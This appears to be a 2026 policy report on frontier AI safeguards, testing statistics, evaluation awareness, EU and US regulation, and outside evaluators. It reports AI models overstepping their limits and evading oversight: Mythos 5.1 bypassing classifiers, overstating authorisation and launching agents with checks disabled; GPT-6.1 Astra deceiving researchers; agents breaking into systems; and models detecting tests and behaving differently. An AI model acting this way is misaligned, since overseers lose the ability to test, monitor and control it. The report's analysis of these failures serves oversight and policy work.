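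*AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an experiment in which researchers reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9% by adding invented documents about well-behaved AI to a middle stage of training. A rate of 9% is still far too high for an agent with access to anything important.

The most useful recent comparison of attached safeguards is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four frontier models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each one to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. FAR.AI's attackers didn't succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't show that others would fail. The tests covered whole products, so the results don't separate the effect of the filters from that of the trained refusals underneath.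 FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that competing developers already use. If that standard is sound, the weaker two products were cheap to defeat mainly because their developers hadn't adopted those defences.

The importance of the filters depends on what the model could do without them. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, after the institute disabled their cyber safeguards, both models broke into a simulated company network that had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted way in. The institute adds that the results don't describe the publicly available models, which have safeguards on.

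### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests of a safeguard and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.03%. A higher failure rate would make the result even less likely, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 0.03%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

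A failure rate of 0.03% over 100 million uses means 30,000 failures. That is the upper limit at that level of confidence. The real number could be zero, and the developer can't tell which from these tests. To lower the limit to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need about 300 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm each one could do. Most people would accept that many rude answers, but even one answer that gives real help with a weapon is too many, and no practical number of tests could rule that out.

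The 0.03% limit holds only if the tests are independent, and developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. If the 10,000 tests were 100 scenarios in 100 wordings each, and the model treated every wording of a scenario alike, the developer would in effect have only 100 tests. The upper limit would then be about 3%, or up to three million failures in 100 million uses.

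Testing also depends on someone noticing the failures. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes an exercise in auditing models before release where automated auditors working alone missed subtle sabotage and people had to read the transcripts. If graders miss half of all failures, 10,000 tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

The hardest condition to meet is that real use resembles the tests. Ordinary users find weak spots by chance, but an attacker looks for one and reuses it, so the failure rate for that attack can go from almost zero to almost 100% overnight. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government imposed export controls after someone found a way around its safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model was back by 1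 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This speed is an advantage of attached safeguards, which a developer can update without retraining the model. But the 99% figure applies to one technique that the company already knew about, and there is no comparable figure for undiscovered techniques.

Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. Together, these behaviours occurred in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That could still mean up to 10,000 cases in 100 million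 outputs, and the rate includes only cases the monitors caught.

Developers can still use tests to inform release decisions, which is the role GovAI gives them, without claiming that the tests prove a model is safe.

### When the model recognises the test

The statistics above depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. Models can increasingly tell the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had become more common and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Such a model may give testers the answer they want and do something else for a customer.

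Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affects what a model does. An automated investigator examines the model's internal activity during a test conversation, and a second model scores the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the figures. Mythos 5.2, released in November, scored 6 or more in 43% of its test conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all slightly older models.

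Taken at face value, the 43% figure would less than double the upper limit on failures. Suppose the same share of the 10,000 clean tests were recognised as tests, and that those gave the developer no information. The remaining 5,700 tests would give an upper limit of about 0.05%, or some 53,000 failures in 100 million uses instead of 30,000.

This calculation is too optimistic because models probably don't recognise tests at random. They are more likely to recognise a test that offers a chance to steal a password and escape undetected, which looks contrived, than one that asks for help with a spreadsheet, which looks like ordinary use. Testers need such contrived scenarios to study the most serious failures. A developer might therefore lose most of its evidence about catastrophic behaviour while keeping nearly all its evidence about routine behaviour, and a single overall percentage can't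 show whether that has happened.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test recognition changes the model's behaviour, in either size or direction. The direction isn't obvious. A model might be on its best behaviour because it thinks someone is watching, or it might take more risks because it thinks the consequences aren't real. The second possibility is a reason for caution about UK AISI's figure of 29.2%, which came from a simulation. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is in a test, and to act as if the consequences may be real. cheema thinks that is the right goal, and wants the company to measure how close its models come to it.

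Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low", because the summer's incidents had left it less certain.

Developers can make tests more realistic, since an inconsistent detail in a simulated file or tool may show a model that it is being tested. They can also rely less on tests. OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with automated agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitoring may be getting harder, however. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that allow a monitor to catch an agent doing something undesirable. They found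 many of these properties weakening, some faster than they had expected. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### A release that testing stopped

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. One clear failure can be enough to show that a model is unsafe. If a model misbehaves even when it may have detected that it is being tested, the developer has little reason to expect it to behave better outside the test.

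OpenAI acted on such a result in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

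OpenAI gave up a flagship product in a very competitive market because of how the model behaved, which counts in favour of testing. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of it. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using a model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as for customers, but that stated aim doesn't show what happened to this model.

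OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but shelved its successor. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's classifiers turned off, and published the simulation results on the day OpenAI confirmed it was shelving the successor. By then, GPT-6 Astra was already on sale with the classifiers on. Perhaps OpenAI thought they were enough to contain the attacks that the institute saw. A classifier that looks for cyberattacks can't do much about a model that deceives its users in ordinary work, so a developer with a deceptive model may have to retrain it or not release it.

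### What tighter limits cost

Stricter filters block more legitimate work, and because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block mostly harmless ones. If a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one request in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million requests it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A lower threshold for blocking would catch more of the harmful requests but would also block many more people with harmless ones.

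Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recalls that many users thought the model had become less intelligent after its return in July, until outside testers found that the weights were the same and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older model. Anthropic later reported that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. paddo attributes the difference to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

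Anthropic replies that it tuned the filters conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, and that it is reducing the errors. Fable 5.1 blocks less harmless work than Fable 5 did at launch, and every user can now search source code for vulnerabilities with it. Its filters still trigger more often than Opus 5's because the company wanted a wider margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. An answer from a weaker fallback model is less disruptive than a refusal, but it may be less safe. paddo reads the system card as showing that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model.

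Filters also take computing power, since they have to check every exchange. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes recent work that combines classifiers with probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal activity. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. The combination greatly reduced the computing power needed and made fewer errors, so better engineering can ease some of the tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

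Filtering the training data has a different drawback, since it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including researchers who develop vaccines and engineers who defend networks. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of an ability that is both commercially valuable and useful for attacks. A developer couldn't sell both Fable and Mythos from one set of weights if those weights lacked the dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests that a developer could train a filtered model for the public and then teach the sensitive material to a second version fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive to add that material. The developer would have to maintain two models, but the public one would hold much less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock.

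For now, Anthropic accommodates legitimate users mainly by vetting them. Biologists and security professionals can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes. This spares them most of the false alarms, but it means developer-side security has to keep the less restricted model away from everyone else. That security failed to keep out the contractors who reached Mythos Preview in April 2026.

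## What do current laws require of developers?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws in force in Europe and the United States that were written with frontier AI in mind. Both require large developers to assess their models' worst dangers and report some incidents. Only the AI Act lets officials examine a model themselves and demand that the developer withdraw it. New York and Illinois have passed laws like California's that take effect on 1 January 2027. The UK has no equivalent law, and the US federal government has had to use powers meant for other purposes.

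### Which models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

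Developers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as examples.

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous. The amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody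 yet knows what the model will be able to do.

Article 55 contains the extra duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders, keep track of serious incidents, and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act therefore requires some developer security and some testing of built-in constraints, but it doesn't name a security level like RAND's SL3 or a maximum failure rate for a safeguard.

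Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to even one person's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies to models with systemic risk and sets deadlines for required incident reports. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm.

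Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it meets the Act's mandatory duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that didn't sign. According to the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and must answer them in more detail.

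### What the EU can do to a developer

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to developers about these duties. It has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, and Christoph describes its powers as a sequence of escalating steps.

The AI Office can start by requiring documents and information under Article 91. If the information is insufficient, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. The developer can't refuse, which is an advantage over voluntary testing.

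Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a particular risk or, in the most serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission may make these binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Under the Act, the Commission may "request" a withdrawal, but it can fine a developer that refuses.

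Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines directly, which avoids the uneven enforcement that resulted when the EU left 27 national authorities to enforce its data protection law.

### How the EU has used these powers

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are meetings with developers about how they assess and reduce risk. It calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't sufficient. This approach makes sense for a new regulator that has a lot to learn about its subject. Christoph worries that the dialogues could produce vague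 assurances, which would lead developers to conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

The AI Office also has few staff to enforce the rules. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on the 60 independent experts of its scientific panel, but the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

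The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly. On 24 August it sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received one. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright. If the 36-person unit had to read all the answers, it would have about one person per company.

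The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. It had not previously mentioned a recall in public in response to specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By mid-October the AI Office had asked both companies about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents they volunteered inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

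On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to its questions. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's report that formal investigations could open that month. Those questions are the only publicly known enforcement over these models, and the Commission has not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a withdrawal.

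### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

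The three laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later rounds of training. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer must publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions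 on them.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
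| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

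A large developer in New York can't operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so registration isn't a safety licence. The more promising part of New York's law is the office's power to make rules, including new reporting requirements, without new legislation.

Illinois is the first state to require audits, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see unredacted documents but can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive pay that depends on the result. The auditor mainly determines whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the other duties in that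 part of the law. The state receives a redacted copy of the audit, so the auditor, a private firm that the developer hires, may see more than the officials who enforce the law.

### What counts as a reportable incident

These laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days or 72 hours. Summaries often shorten the term to "safety incidents", but the legal definition is far narrower than that suggests. It depends on "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, such as expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape from the control of the developer or user.

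The wording of the incident definition is almost identical in the text of California's law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois Act. An incident has to fit one of these descriptions:

| The legal definition | An example that falls outside it |
|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Spies steal the weights and nobody gets hurt |
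| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | An agent's cyberattack does $10 million of damage and could not have done much more |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | An agent escapes its sandbox and destroys another company's data |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | A model deceives a customer, or misleads its developer about something minor |

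None of the three laws therefore requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights alone, though most of RAND's security measures exist to prevent it. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report such a theft. The difference matters because stolen weights may do no visible harm for months, and an early warning would be most useful during that time.

Only the definition's deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. Including it is sensible because a model that undermines its developer's monitoring is a warning of worse to come. But the clause doesn't clearly cover a model that breaks into a third party's computers without trying to deceive its developer, so it is doubtful that California's law covered the break-ins of summer 2026.

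The whistleblower section of California's law uses a slightly wider definition, which also counts a theft of weights that causes loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't widen what the company has to report.

The public may learn little from the incident reports developers file, because all three states exempt them from their public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

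### How much the penalties matter

A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. A 3% fine under the EU's law would cost the larger company $1.5 billion. State penalties apply to each violation, so several could add up, but a large developer could pay the maximum many times over with little effect on its finances. Bad publicity and the risk of losing customers are probably stronger deterrents.

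California and New York also restrict these penalties to large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident, but neither law sets a civil penalty if it doesn't. That could matter for a well-funded start-up that has trained a very capable model but hasn't sold much yet.

### Britain, Washington and Beijing

The UK has no law specifically about the safety of frontier models, though its general laws, such as those on hacking, still apply. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with developers' voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) stressed that the institute isn't a regulator. In the committee's view, voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree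 about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a release.

No US federal law requires what California, New York and Illinois require of developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models, but by agreement with their developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that a proposal for a permanent federal AI Safety Board was still only a Senate bill in the autumn. Crowell & Moring argue that the three state laws amount to a national framework in the meantime. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The argument is plausible because a developer is unlikely to write a separate safety framework for the rest of the country, but Congress could override the state laws.

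The federal government can act against a model at short notice, as it did with the export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had the model back in service with a new filter about three weeks after its launch. The controls did more in three weeks to make a developer fix something quickly than the AI Act did in its first four months of enforcement. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, and they don't include a published safety standard or a routine for testing models.

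China's central binding rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they largely do not cover models kept inside a company. A company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Chinese officials have also published an AI Safety Governance Framework that discusses loss of control, but compliance is voluntary.

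### What law can do that the other layers can't

Security measures and built-in constraints work only if developers adopt them. Law can require a reluctant company and its competitors to do so, which makes a developer that spends heavily on protection less likely to fall behind its rivals.

Law can also make developers' promises enforceable. Outsiders have argued over whether Anthropic meets its own security commitments, with no good way to settle the question. In California, a large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, and the Attorney General could take such a dispute to court. Developers also can't forbid employees who work on these risks from reporting a violation to the authorities, or punish them for doing so.

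The drawback is that each developer writes its own framework, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less. It can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends required transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument for starting with disclosure, but disclosure doesn't strengthen a weak safeguard, and none of the three states sets a minimum standard for safeguards.

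Fewer laws give regulators the power to stop a model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September by its own choice. If it had decided to sell the model in Europe instead, the European Commission could have demanded access to the model, evaluated it and sought its withdrawal. Officials in California and New York have no comparable power under their states' new laws. They can seek penalties in court if a developer's paperwork is missing or false, or if the developer breaks its own framework. But a developer that honestly reports a dangerous model and follows a weak framework may not have broken any rule.

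### Where the laws fall short

Regulators mostly learn about models from the companies that make them. The developer chooses the tests, writes the summary and decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident. The state laws also let it redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger its cybersecurity, if it describes and justifies the cuts. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which redacted its caveats on six of ten weight controls, gives an idea of how much such cuts can remove. The EU can evaluate a model directly, but someone there first has to suspect a problem. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA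 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to another Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, so the complaint may be about timing, though the information came from OpenAI in both accounts.

Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using a tenth as many about 27 months later. The new model would be well below the American thresholds and right at the edge of the EU's. The EU can designate such a model anyway. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them. California's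 law acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

Even prompt enforcement is slow compared with an AI agent. The break-ins came to light in July, and in December the Commission was still reading the companies' answers. The EU's record with large online platforms suggests this pace is normal. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal cases within months of gaining powers over the platforms in 2023 but issued no fines in the first year. An incident report that arrives after 72 hours, or 15 days, can help other companies avoid the same mistake, but it is too late to stop an agent that finished its work in an afternoon.

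These laws have limited territorial reach. New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The EU can have a model removed only from its own market, and a developer can avoid the rules by not selling there. The British committee noted that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could set conditions for selling those models in the UK, but Parliament would have much less influence over how the firms train and test them.

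## What can outsiders check for themselves?

Outsiders can test the models they have access to, and since early 2026 a few have also worked inside the companies that build them. Developers still decide most of what these outsiders see and can usually end their access. Developers have much less control over the traces a model leaves on other people's computers, but those traces only show behaviour that reached systems outside the developer's own.

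The European Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model but has not announced using it, so nearly all outside checking still depends on the developer's consent.

| Channel | Access it needs | What it can establish | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by government institutes and independent evaluators | An account or API key, ideally with filters off and the model's reasoning visible | What a model can do and how it behaves in tests | The developer, unless it has published the weights |
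| Assessors inside the company | Internal data, staff and sometimes unreleased models | How the company uses and monitors its models, and whether its public statements match its records | The developer |
| Whistleblowers | A job at the company | Facts the company has kept to itself | The developer can lock an employee out, but can't erase what they know |
| Computing providers | Bills and records of chip use | How much computation a customer could have done | The provider, or a developer that moves elsewhere |
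| Traces on other systems | Public archives or a victim's logs | That an agent did something, and sometimes whose agent it was | Whoever keeps the records |

### Testing a model from outside

An evaluator's findings depend on how much access it has to the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a range of access levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal activity, and white-box access includes the weights, the training data and the developer's documents.

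Evaluators with only black-box access can catch a model doing something dangerous, but they can't easily tell whether the model has recognised that it is being tested. Seeing the model's reasoning or internal activity helps with that.

The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has focused on national security since 2025, including hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. Unlike private evaluators, government institutes can draw on classified knowledge of weapons. But both institutes need a developer's agreement to test a model before release.

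Private evaluators also depend on the developer at that stage. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. Its review is therefore closer to a second opinion on the company's data than to an independent measurement. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

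Evaluators have more freedom after a model is released. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations, done without company involvement, of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its developer can't block such a test. But testing released models reveals little about the stronger ones a company may already be using internally.

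### Assessors inside the company

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about their use, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without people knowing. Tests of released products couldn't have supported that conclusion, since it depends partly on how well the companies monitor their own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

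In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

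Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can instead see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this kind of access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members had company hardware, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

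Under the earlier, weaker terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report when writing their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

METR did its most detailed work inside a single company at Anthropic, where it examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. If it is, new models will arrive faster and outsiders will have less time to test each one.

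According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to try the models themselves.

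Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than open-ended ones. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fit about equally well. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that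 its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain, so the index alone doesn't answer the question. METR also based its judgement on evidence that the public can't see.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help, instead of twice the old pace.

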